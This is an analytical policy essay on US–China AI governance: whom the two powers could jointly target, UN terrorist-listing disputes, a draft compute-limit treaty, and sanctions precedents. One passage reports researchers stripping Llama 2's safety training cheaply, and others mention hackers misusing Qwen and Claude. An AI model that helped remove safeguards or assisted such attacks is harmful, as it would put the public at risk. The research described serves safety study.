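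Private firms do most of the work in AI, which makes nuclear export controls a much weaker precedent for models than for chips. Gheorghe treats countries rather than companies as the suppliers because nuclear firms needed their governments' permission to export. Chip exporters need licences too, and a cartel of chip suppliers would have few members. But a buyer needs only two sellers to play one off against the other, and the two most important are American and Chinese. A company that publishes a model's weights has no particular buyer to refuse, and the nuclear suppliers' group never had to control anything like that.

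The nuclear powers also kept their own weapons while they stopped other countries from getting them. The Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled between 1968 and 1986, yet most countries stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they gained from their neighbours' restraint. This is some evidence that Washington and Beijing could restrain third parties without fully restraining themselves, at least where the danger is misuse. The precedent is much less relevant to loss of control, since a neighbour's restraint would not protect a country from an AI accident in California or Hangzhou.

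The two governments now seem to treat their friends more as the superpowers did in the 1950s than as they did in 1968. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) summarises research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller on how Washington and Moscow first shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China, and soon afterwards set up the International Atomic Energy Agency to place safeguards on it. Washington now sells chips to the Gulf, and Beijing offers open models to the BRICS countries. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the superpowers changed their minds because of trouble with their own allies. So far, no friend of either government has used a powerful AI system of its own to defy it.

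## Could they agree on terrorists and criminals instead of states?

Washington and Beijing would risk much less by acting against terrorist groups and criminal gangs than against each other's partners, because such groups host no military bases and sign no trade deals. Officials call them non-state actors, meaning they act for no government. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 urges countries to fight the malicious use of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups, and the Trump administration has raised the same concern with Beijing.

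### The protocol Bessent announced

On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Anthropic had announced Mythos five weeks earlier, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt the financial system (AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*). In the same interview, Bessent said Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into the rules and roll them out to the world, but Beijing would not describe a joint protocol in those terms.

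MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that five days later the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the planned dialogue but not the protocol.

By 21 September, four months after Bessent announced the protocol, the two governments had still not begun discussing what it would cover. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had negotiated for twelve hours in New York the day before. Arizona Daily Star's *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent said on the 21st that the two sides wanted "to start discussing protocols" so that they could agree on the leading dangers, and gave uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as examples. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* adds that he had in mind the spread of cyber and biological weapons.

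China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so AI is discussed in the same forum as tariffs. According to China's account of the Washington summit that week, the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the phrase and notes that the measures agreed at the summit include no enforcement or verification.

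The reported results of the November meeting in Shenzhen do not include the protocol. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI and drug control, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In an interview after his return, Bessent praised the understanding on military decisions but also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If American officials see Chinese models as the hackers' weapon, they will be tempted to ask for limits on Chinese companies when Beijing expects to discuss criminals.

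### What American and Chinese experts propose

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a "Track II" dialogue on AI, whose participants don't officially represent their governments. Two American and two Chinese participants set out their views in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

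Kyle Chan, one of the Americans, makes three proposals. The two countries could agree on what their models must refuse to do in hacking, chemistry and biology, so that a user turned away by an American model could not get the same help from a Chinese one. They could share information about people who try to misuse models, including example prompts and possible identities. They could also open a hotline in case a group attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. Biological weapons worry Chan most, because AI could guide people without expertise through obtaining materials and making a pathogen, and could help them spread it, which would otherwise be a major obstacle.

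Chan's first proposal doesn't require the two governments to agree about who is dangerous, because the models would refuse everybody. To exchange information, they would have to agree on each case. The hotline depends on each government believing the other when it denies responsibility.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese authors, thinks the two countries could agree more easily on terrorists and criminals than on military or economic affairs, because they have "highly overlapping threat perceptions" and would be restricting third parties, not each other. He doubts that two countries are enough, because malicious users will look for the least regulated system anywhere, a problem he calls "security arbitrage". He wants the two powers to begin together and then take the work to the UN. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua also counts AI's usefulness to terrorist organisations among the shared risks, but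 denies that cooperation would create a "G2", a directorate of two powers (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). A target list that Washington and Beijing drew up privately would be quite different from what either man proposes.

Qi Haotian, the other Chinese author in the Brookings collection, warns that state and non-state domains "are not insulated from one another". He is writing more about technology than about government-backed armed groups. Models, data, cloud services and engineers cross borders, and private companies and individual developers stand between the governments that regulate AI and the people who misuse it. Two governments could therefore keep all their promises to each other without affecting the people they were worried about. He would also tie any cooperation to helping poorer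 countries develop their own regulation, and he opposes "technological exclusion".

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's ideas but doubts they would be enough. Nuclear sites can be inspected because they are large and distinctive, unlike computers and biological laboratories. He expects Chan's measures to work only if the major powers stop using the same technologies against one another. The authors' broad agreement is also weak evidence of their governments' views, since people who spend years in such a dialogue are more likely than most officials to believe in cooperation.

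### When a shared enemy becomes a shared target

The invented example shows how Zheng could be right. Both governments dislike Z, the group with few chips, but as long as they ignore loss of control, neither acts against it, because its chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability is only 0.05. Suppose Z gets hold of a powerful model and that chance rises to 0.3, while both governments still ignore loss of control. Washington's figure becomes 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and Beijing's becomes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Both are above the line of 1, and Z is the only name on both lists.

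The result depends on Z being an enemy of both countries. If Z mostly attacked a rival of China's, Beijing's M would be close to zero or negative, and Z would stay off China's list however capable it became. The UN has run into this problem with real groups.

### How the UN lists terrorists

In Resolution 1267 of 1999, the Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban, and it soon extended them to al-Qaida. A separate committee has handled the Taliban since 2011, and in 2015 the Council added Islamic State to the title and criteria of the original list. The committee that oversees that list, still known as the 1267 committee, has the same fifteen members as the Council and decides by consensus.

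Any UN member can propose a name. If no committee member objects within ten working days, the name goes on the list, and every country must freeze the person's assets, refuse them entry and deny them weapons. A committee member that wants more time can place a hold, normally for up to six months, which can be extended by three. When the hold expires, that member must either let the name through or object, and a single objection blocks it. The committee works in private, so a government can protect someone for months without explaining itself in public.

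The list contains roughly 250 people and 90 groups. The United States, China and Russia could each have blocked almost any of these names and did not, so they do agree on al-Qaida and Islamic State. The committee publishes no count of holds, but diplomats have told reporters about many of them. The table covers twelve names whose cases the press reported between 2016 and 2025. It is not a full count, and easy cases rarely make the news.

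| Names | Proposed by | Held or blocked by | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masood Azhar | India in 2016; the US, Britain and France in 2017 and 2019 | China | Listed in May 2019 |
| Abdul Rehman Makki | India and the US, 2022 | China | Listed in January 2023 |
| Four other Pakistanis | India and the US, 2022 | China | Not listed |
| Four Indians | Pakistan, 2019–2020 | The US and other Western members | Not listed |
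| Balochistan Liberation Army and its Majeed Brigade | Pakistan and China, 2025 | The US, Britain and France | Not listed |

Only two of the twelve reached the list. All twelve cases come from the conflict between India and Pakistan or from Pakistan's internal wars, and China took Pakistan's side every time. This is narrower than a general disagreement about terrorism, but it is what we would expect when a state backs an ally.

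Azhar founded Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistani militant group that the committee had listed in 2001 with both American and Chinese agreement. India first tried to add Azhar himself in 2009, and China stopped it. In February 2019 a suicide bomber from the group killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. France, Britain and the United States proposed Azhar again, and China placed another hold. The United States then circulated a draft resolution in the Security Council, where China would have had to veto it openly. China gave way, and the committee listed Azhar on 1 May, ten years after India's first attempt. The published reasons did not mention the bombing.

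The Baloch case is more discouraging, because both governments regard the group as terrorist. It has killed Chinese citizens in Pakistan, and Washington put it on its own list of foreign terrorist organisations in August 2025. A month later the United States held up the proposal to list it at the UN, reportedly because the evidence did not connect it with al-Qaida or Islamic State. That may be a sincere reading of the committee's rules. But the listing would also have given Pakistan and China a diplomatic success against India's wishes, and the hold let Washington avoid saying which consideration mattered.

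### Who counts as a terrorist

Agreement can also end after a group is listed. In September 2002 the committee, with American support, listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a group of Uighur militants from China's Xinjiang region. Washington wanted China's help against al-Qaida at the time. In 2020 the State Department dropped the group from one of its own terrorist lists, saying that for more than a decade there had been no credible evidence that it still existed. The UN still lists it, and UN monitors report on its fighters in Syria and Afghanistan, who mostly call themselves the Turkistan Islamic Party.

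By 2020 the United States was accusing China of mass abuses against Uighurs, and Beijing was defending its policies as counterterrorism. China had also labeled people as terrorists who had no known part in violence. In 2003 its police ministry named Dolkun Isa, a Uighur activist living in Germany who later became president of the World Uyghur Congress, as a terrorist. Interpol circulated a wanted notice for him at China's request and withdrew it in 2018.

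If Chan's exchange of information existed, Beijing might report that a Uighur organisation in Munich was using an American model to plan attacks. American officials would have to decide whether this was a warning or a request to spy on dissidents. They would probably ask for the evidence, and Beijing would probably decline to reveal how it got it. After a few such cases, each government might stop reading the other's reports.

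### A rule that names nobody

The Security Council took a different approach to weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540, which names no group or person. The resolution, adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to refrain from helping non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to criminalize their attempts to do so, and to control the relevant materials and exports. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network for selling nuclear technology had just come to light. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the resolution but might not have voted for one that named Khan.

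China also supported UN Security Council Resolution 1540, after the sponsors removed a reference to stopping ships at sea. More than 180 states have since reported on their compliance. In exchange for this broad support, the resolution lets each government decide for itself who the offenders are. A committee reviews the reports and offers help with drafting laws, but it does not impose sanctions, so a state that quietly tolerates a weapons network on its territory risks little more than embarrassing questions.

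A similar resolution on AI could require every state to punish anyone who knowingly provides a model to people making weapons of mass destruction. Some of this may already be law. Resolution 1540 forbids assisting such people, although its controls on technology refer to treaties and export lists that were not written with chatbots in mind. The sanctions on al-Qaida and Islamic State expressly cover internet hosting and related services, so a company that knowingly sold either group access to a model would arguably be breaking them. The remaining problem is detection, since a buyer would be unlikely to reveal that it belonged to either group.

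### Hackers who work for a government

In cyberattacks, whether a hacker counts as a state actor often depends on who paid for the particular job. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, and two Chinese police officers. They said i-Soon billed China's security ministries between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it also hacked some targets on its own initiative and tried to sell the results. If that is accurate, the same employees worked as both government contractors and freelance criminals.

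Exchanging information about such people would be awkward for both sides. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Under Chan's proposal, the United States would report such hackers to the government it suspected of sponsoring them. China's list of malicious users would be just as unwelcome in Washington. In April 2025 police in Harbin offered rewards for help in catching three people they accused of hacking the Asian Winter Games for the US National Security Agency.

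Agreement on ordinary criminals ought to be easier, and both governments sometimes want the same man, but they competed over the case of Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born head of a Cambodian business group. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged him with running online fraud from compounds full of forced workers, and moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin. The following month a Chinese government cybersecurity centre claimed that American state hackers had stolen that bitcoin years before. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China.

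### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. All of Chan's safeguards, and most of the information he wants the governments to exchange, depend on that control. A developer gives up that control when it releases a model's weights. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics processor and less than $200. The modified model refused about 1% of harmful requests in one of their tests. Russian military hackers have already sent instructions to Alibaba's Qwen through an American hosting company. A criminal gang could do the same, or run the model on its own machine, where nobody else would see the requests.

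MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem and want American and Chinese engineers to work on it together. But they think Washington would be making a mistake if it used the talks to press China to restrict its models. Nearly all of China's leading models are open, so Beijing would see the request as an attempt to hold back its companies. The Trump administration also encourages American developers to publish weights. This is sensible advice for keeping the talks going, but it means that a protocol to keep the strongest models from non-state actors would not cover the easiest way for those actors to get one.

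How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. If Chinese developers are between six months and two years behind and keep publishing their best work, a model that hacks as well as Mythos did in April 2026 would be free to download sometime between October 2026 and April 2028. A protocol that covered only closed models would therefore allow about six months to two years for repairs. Banks and power companies could use that time well, but it would do little about biological weapons, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to disease in a year.

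### The list that might last

Makers of biological weapons are the best candidates for joint action. An epidemic that began in Pakistan, Texas or Xinjiang could reach both countries within weeks, so neither government could expect a group with a contagious pathogen to harm only its rival. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists such weapons among the two governments' shared concerns, and both belong to the treaty that bans them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to spread anthrax in 1993 and killed commuters with sarin gas in 1995, had no government to defend it at the UN.

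Even to agree on terrorists and criminals, the two governments would have to leave each other's laboratories out of the discussion. American officials have long questioned whether China fully complies with the biological weapons treaty, and Chinese officials have accused the United States of secret work at Fort Detrick and in Ukraine. They could avoid that argument with a definition close to the one in Resolution 1540, limited to people acting without any state's authority. But that definition would not cover a group that a government was secretly helping.

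A published list would do little against a few people in a rented laboratory, because they would read it. A confidential tip to the other country's police would do more, and rivals have shared such tips before. In December 2017 Putin thanked Trump for American intelligence that helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg. But in March 2024 he dismissed public American warnings as blackmail, and three days later Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside Moscow. A tip can work even if the two countries define terrorism differently, as long as the one receiving it believes the report.

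The channel could also close at short notice. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs and cross-border crime, and the two countries did not resume their work on drugs until after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. If tips about pathogens went through the trade consultations in which the two governments held their AI dialogue in September, a tariff dispute could interrupt the tips too.

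## Could a limit on computing power replace a list of names?

Resolution 1540 won Pakistan's vote partly because it named nobody. Governments could apply the same idea to AI by forbidding any training run above a certain size, wherever it took place, so officials would not have to say which countries they feared. The size of a run would be the number of arithmetic operations it used, called floating-point operations or FLOP.

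### How the limit would work

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run in advance, hand over its code and data for review, use only approved methods and train under supervision. Anyone could train a new model below 10²² without permission. A separate cap of 10²³ would apply to further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect.

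The draft needs no list of names because enforcing it doesn't require judging motives. In Walt's theory, governments judge a threat partly by the intentions behind it, and Washington and Beijing disagree most about intentions. Under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A French company and a Russian bank would break the rule by the same conduct, and neither could cite its allies as a defense.

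The limit would be useless if people could train in secret, so the draft also regulates hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could monitor. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster that small would take too long to reach the ban. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in the 8-bit format they assume. They also assume that the chips achieve half their maximum speed:

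16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that rate, a small cluster would take about 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, so its owner could enter the supervised range without anyone noticing. The threshold for the ban is a hundred times higher, and the same chips would need about two years to reach it.

Ten such clusters working together would need only 73 days. Training one model across scattered sites is difficult, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the same institute as the draft, lists it among the developments that could defeat a limit on compute. The draft would therefore ban research into how to do it.

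Under the treaty, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, with the coalition tracking each sale, but the rules would by default bar sales to non-members. The treaty would not need to list hostile countries, because a government that did not want to be bound would exclude itself by not joining.

### Where the names come back

Even if a member obeyed every limit, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve any supervised run in writing before it could start, and either could refuse. Mistral would need a Chinese signature to train a medium-sized model in Paris, and Sber would need an American one to do the same in Moscow. The draft doesn't require inspectors to treat countries alike, so a government that distrusted a country could reject its applications one at a time without ever publishing a ranking.

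Selling chipmaking machines to another member would require consensus in the Executive Council, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the treaty. The United States and China would be the Council's only initial members, so they would have to agree on how far they trusted South Korea, India or Russia. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for this rule, since a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. But the rule brings back the kind of judgment about countries that the compute limit was meant to avoid.

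Suspected cheating would be even harder to handle. A member could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve each search by consensus. If Washington suspected that a friend of China's had a secret cluster, Beijing could block the search, and Washington could do the same for Israel or Japan. Both powers would still have their own spies and everything the coalition's technical staff collect, so Washington might be convinced of a violation that it could not get anyone to confirm.

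The draft encourages members to look for dangerous projects in non-member countries but does not oblige them to. Scher and colleagues think an obligation is unnecessary because they expect every government to want to watch for superintelligence. But if Beijing worries mainly about misuse, it has little reason to search for a Pakistani project, or to tell Washington about one it finds.

Article XII would let any member state take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a data centre, without asking the Council first. The state would need credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the treaty, was breaking the limits in order to build superintelligence, or was about to. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking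 and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

Under the draft, a member state could judge its own evidence and destroy a suspected building without anyone's consent, although inspectors would need the consent of both the United States and China to enter one. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so either power could presumably block a finding against itself or a friend. If India and Pakistan both joined, either could strike the other's data centre and call the strike protective, and its patron could hold up the review.

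Scher and colleagues reply that governments will act in self-defence whether or not a treaty allows it, and that written conditions at least make abuse harder. They are probably right about emergencies. But each government would still choose its own targets, and the other would learn of them only after an attack.

### Who has crossed each line

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power developers use, lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The list runs to about mid-2025. If Google's models count as American, 26 come from the United States and four from China. The others are Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, from France, and Metabrain, which the Saudi state oil company Aramco announced in 2024.

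Epoch's table *Compute-intensive models* also covers smaller models, up to early 2025. A threshold of 10²⁴ adds Falcon-180B, from the UAE, at about 3.8 × 10²⁴, and a model from AI Singapore at 8.0 × 10²⁴. But AI Singapore started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training accounts for all but about 8 × 10²² of that total. Under the draft, AI Singapore's own work would have needed supervision but stayed under the cap of 10²³ on further training.

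It is also unclear whether Britain has crossed the first two lines. The table labels some of Google's Gemini models as both American and British, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain has crossed both lines if a model counts toward the country where its laboratory is based, but neither if it counts toward the owner's country.

The table below also shows how many H100 chips a developer would need to reach each limit in 90 days, at the speeds assumed in the draft, and what the chips would cost at 2025 prices. The country counts are minimums, because other developers have released large models since.

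| Line (operations) | Third countries with a listed model above it | H100 chips for a 90-day run | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | France, Saudi Arabia, UAE; Britain by address; Singapore only if Meta's training counts | About 130 | About $4 million |
| 10²⁵ | France, Saudi Arabia; Britain by address | About 1,300 | About $41 million |
| 10²⁶ | None | About 13,000 | About $406 million |

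Two of the three French and Saudi models are so close to 10²⁵ that a small error could put them below it. Epoch multiplies Metabrain's 250 billion parameters by 7 trillion pieces of training data, and by roughly six operations for each combination, to get 1.05 × 10²⁵. If Aramco used 5% less data, Saudi Arabia would no longer be on the list. The estimate for Mistral Large, about 1.1 × 10²⁵, depends on a reported training budget and a guess about the price of renting chips. When Epoch tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outside estimates are accurate enough to compare countries but not to accuse one, so the draft requires developers to report in advance and admit inspectors.

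### How the number chooses sides

None of the countries in the table is as close a partner of China as Russia or Pakistan, so a ban at 10²⁴ would seem to mainly affect countries that buy American chips. But the table is already out of date, and Russia probably now belongs in it. Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra has about 700 billion parameters, close to the 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train by Epoch's estimate. If Sber trained its model in a similar way, Russia now falls between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. This is a guess from size alone, and models of equal size can take very different amounts of computing to train.

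If the guess is right, moving the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ would free Russia and the UAE while still stopping France and Saudi Arabia from repeating their largest runs. Without mentioning Russia, Beijing could propose the higher limit as a reasonable compromise that would protect its most important partner, and Washington could defend on safety grounds the lower limit, which would also stop Sber.

At 10²⁶, the limit would not have affected any third country on Epoch's list. The only two models with estimates above it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, are American. Washington would probably see such a limit as an attempt to hold back American companies, at least until Chinese models of that size appeared.

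Hardware gives a similar picture of who could cross a line next. Israel's national supercomputer, with 1,000 chips that are each faster than an H100, could pass 10²⁵ in a few months. To pass 10²⁶, a country would need thousands more, such as the 35,000 that the United States approved for G42 or the 260,000 that Nvidia promised South Korea. Countries that depend on Huawei would find this much harder. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. As the line rises, a larger share of the countries able to cross it would be ones that buy their chips from American companies.

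The choice of limit also affects safety. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. With a limit ten times higher, developers could reach the same ability about two years sooner at the slowest rate, or about seven months sooner at the fastest. A government that accepted the higher limit of 10²⁵ to spare a friend would give up that much time.

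The two powers would have to revisit the limit regularly. As methods improved, a ban above a fixed limit would permit more and more capable models, so the coalition would need to lower the limit. Thresholds that only trigger paperwork face the opposite pressure. Epoch AI concluded in a study that regulators using compute thresholds will have to either supervise many more models or raise the thresholds over time. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ is a paperwork threshold, since it marks models that may pose "systemic risks" without forbidding them. In an urgent case, the head of the coalition's technical staff could lower the ban's limit alone for thirty days. After that, the Executive Council would have to approve the change, and its members would know whose next model it would stop.

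### Earlier rules that named nobody

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used a date in place of a list. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so everyone knew that the five countries that qualified were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. India called the treaty discriminatory and never signed. It later tested nuclear weapons, but it still counts under the treaty as a state without them.

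Washington and Moscow had both opposed China's bomb, but the cutoff date in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave China the same legal status as Britain when China joined in 1992. A general rule can commit the countries that write it to a result they would not have chosen if they had been naming countries.

The AI draft has a similar date. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by the middle of 2025. The treaty would let people keep using these because many were already free to download. A country without such a model could not train one, though it could still run Llama or Qwen. The best closed models would stay with their owners, most of which are American, so the starting date would preserve an American advantage, and Beijing would want to choose it carefully.

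The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls exports mainly through lists of goods. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors, fuel and similar items to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all its nuclear facilities. The condition named no country, but it excluded India, Pakistan and Israel, which each had facilities closed to inspectors.

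In September 2008, after a long American campaign, the group's 45 members agreed to exempt India. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. The United States wanted India as a partner, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and did not get it.

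The United States got around the condition for a friend by persuading the other members to change the rule, and China did so for Pakistan by deciding that the rule did not apply. When China joined the group in 2004, it already had agreements to build reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. A few years later it agreed to build two more there and claimed that its earlier commitments covered them. The United States said that they needed an exemption, but China built them without seeking one and later supplied two larger reactors near Karachi. Inspectors have access to these reactors, so the sales did not directly help Pakistan make bombs.

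The governments that founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 agreed on which goods were dangerous but not on which customers were. The 33 founders, including Russia and the members of the Western alliance, set it up to coordinate exports of conventional arms and dual-use technology. It replaced a Cold War committee that had restricted sales to the communist countries and let each member block another's exports. The United States wanted the new group to concentrate on Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which it considered pariahs. Other members refused to name those countries in the founding document, and Russia was selling arms to Iran. The document says that the arrangement is not directed against any state, and it leaves each government to decide on its own exports.

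The members did agree on detailed lists of weapons and technology, and they tell one another about some of the sales they refuse. But membership did not stop Russia from agreeing in 2005 to sell air-defence missiles to Iran, and China has never joined. The lists have become harder to update since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because changes require consensus. In 2024 the United States and several partners introduced matching controls on some chipmaking and quantum technology outside the arrangement.

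A compute limit is more demanding than any of these lists because it would also restrict what the suppliers do at home. The Wassenaar members could keep developing weapons, and the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would force the leading American and Chinese companies to stop training new frontier models. The two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute behind notable frontier models, according to the commentator Poleg's chart of Epoch's data to August 2026. Most of the immediate burden would therefore fall on the two governments that would have to propose the limit, whereas a list of foreign names would place no burden on their own companies.

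### What an imperfect rule still settles

Even with exceptions like these, a rule has an advantage over a list. Under a list, a project is legal until both powers name it, so a patron can protect its friend by refusing to agree. A compute limit would make any large run illegal unless both powers permitted it. The draft allows exemptions for safe uses, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but either power could veto one, so a patron that wanted to help a friend would have to persuade its rival. For example, Washington had to win over 44 other governments to get India its exemption, and India had to make promises in return.

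The reversal does not extend to accusations, because both powers would still have to agree that a secret run had taken place before the Council could act on it. So a limit should work best against projects that need something from outside, such as approval, chips or machines. It would do much less against a country that already had enough hardware and a patron willing to refuse inspections. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or threats might be enough to deal with a few countries that refuse to let others track their chips. But enough untracked chips there could make the limit unenforceable.

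A numerical limit can also replace a political dispute that no experiment could settle, such as whether a country is dangerous, with a technical one. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, a limit that Scher and colleagues cite as a model for theirs. During the 1980s, Washington said Moscow had probably exceeded it. Many American seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger there. In 1988 each government let the other measure a nuclear test on its own territory, and two years later the treaty took effect with stricter rules for verification.

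Governments would have similar disputes over AI, such as whether Meta's training counts towards Singapore's total or whether two linked runs are really one. Engineers from both countries could settle many of these in advance by agreeing on how to count operations. But nobody can yet measure a training run reliably from outside the data centre, whereas Soviet and American scientists could detect each other's nuclear explosions from thousands of kilometres away. Inspectors would have to enter the building, and under the draft either power could keep them out of a suspected data centre.

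The limit would also fail to prevent much of the misuse the two governments fear. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but Barnett notes that a few chips are enough to run the trained model. The Russian hackers who used Qwen in 2025 did no training of their own. If officials in Washington or Beijing worry mainly about what a hostile government could do with existing models, they would sign the limit and keep their private lists.

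## What happens to a regime without agreed targets?

Washington and Beijing could sign a limit on computing power and still disagree about whose projects to stop. The great powers voted together for sanctions on North Korea and Iran, but after 2017 they disagreed over whether to keep enforcing them. Although nuclear programmes are easier to detect than AI projects, these two cases are probably the best guide to what happens to a target list once one side no longer supports it.

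### The end of the North Korea panel

From 2009, a panel of UN experts tracked breaches of the sanctions on North Korea and reported to the Security Council, which had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024 thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, and the panel closed on 30 April. Russia was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, and the panel had begun to look into the trade, so the veto protected Russia as well as North Korea.

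The sanctions themselves are still in force. In October 2024 the United States and ten friendly countries, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do the panel's work outside the UN. In May 2025 it published a report on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, in which it complained that Russia had weakened a system it "had previously upheld". It published another on North Korean hacking and IT work that October.

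The new team can investigate and publish, but it has less standing than the old panel. North Korea calls it illegal and unconnected to the UN, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. The *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, notes that some Council members also seem to doubt the team's authority. The UN committee that oversees the sanctions had no chair at the time, because members couldn't agree on who should lead the Council's committees.

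North Korea has also gained a second patron. China had agreed to increasingly tight sanctions up to 2017, but Russia now needs ammunition and signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea in June 2024. Security Council Report cites a South Korean institute's estimate that North Korea had sent 21,000 troops to Russia by the end of 2025, and a British group's estimate that Russian ships had carried 8 to 11 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea since mid-2023. Both estimates come from countries that oppose the trade. Even if they are too high, Russia wanted North Korea's help badly enough to change sides after joining the other great powers in sanctioning it.

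An AI project under pressure could do the same. If Washington cut off G42, the company could offer Beijing a large customer in the Gulf, and if Beijing pressed a Pakistani laboratory, Pakistan could offer Washington help on another issue. Either patron would only need to want what it was offered more than it wanted the project stopped.

Shielding also creates safe havens. American officials say many of the North Korean IT workers who earn money for their government under false names live in China and Russia, although the Security Council told every country in 2017 to send North Korean workers home. AI researchers could find similar shelter. Barnett warns that restrictions on research would weaken if researchers moved to states that are hard to monitor. But he adds that few people can push the frontier forward, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them in secret.

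A friendly country could also shelter an AI project paid for with stolen money. The US State Department alleges that North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $400 million in about three months (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). At 2025 prices, $400 million would buy about 13,000 H100 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. North Korea isn't known to have bought anywhere near that many chips, and it has other uses for the money. But if a friendly country hosted the computers, North Korea would not have to smuggle any chips home.

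### Two readings of one resolution

In the 2015 agreement with Iran, Russia and China gave up the power to veto the return of UN sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 onward Iran exceeded its limits on enrichment. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany told the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach, which gave the Council thirty days to decide whether to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September only four of the fifteen members voted to keep them lifted. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the decision for six months also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

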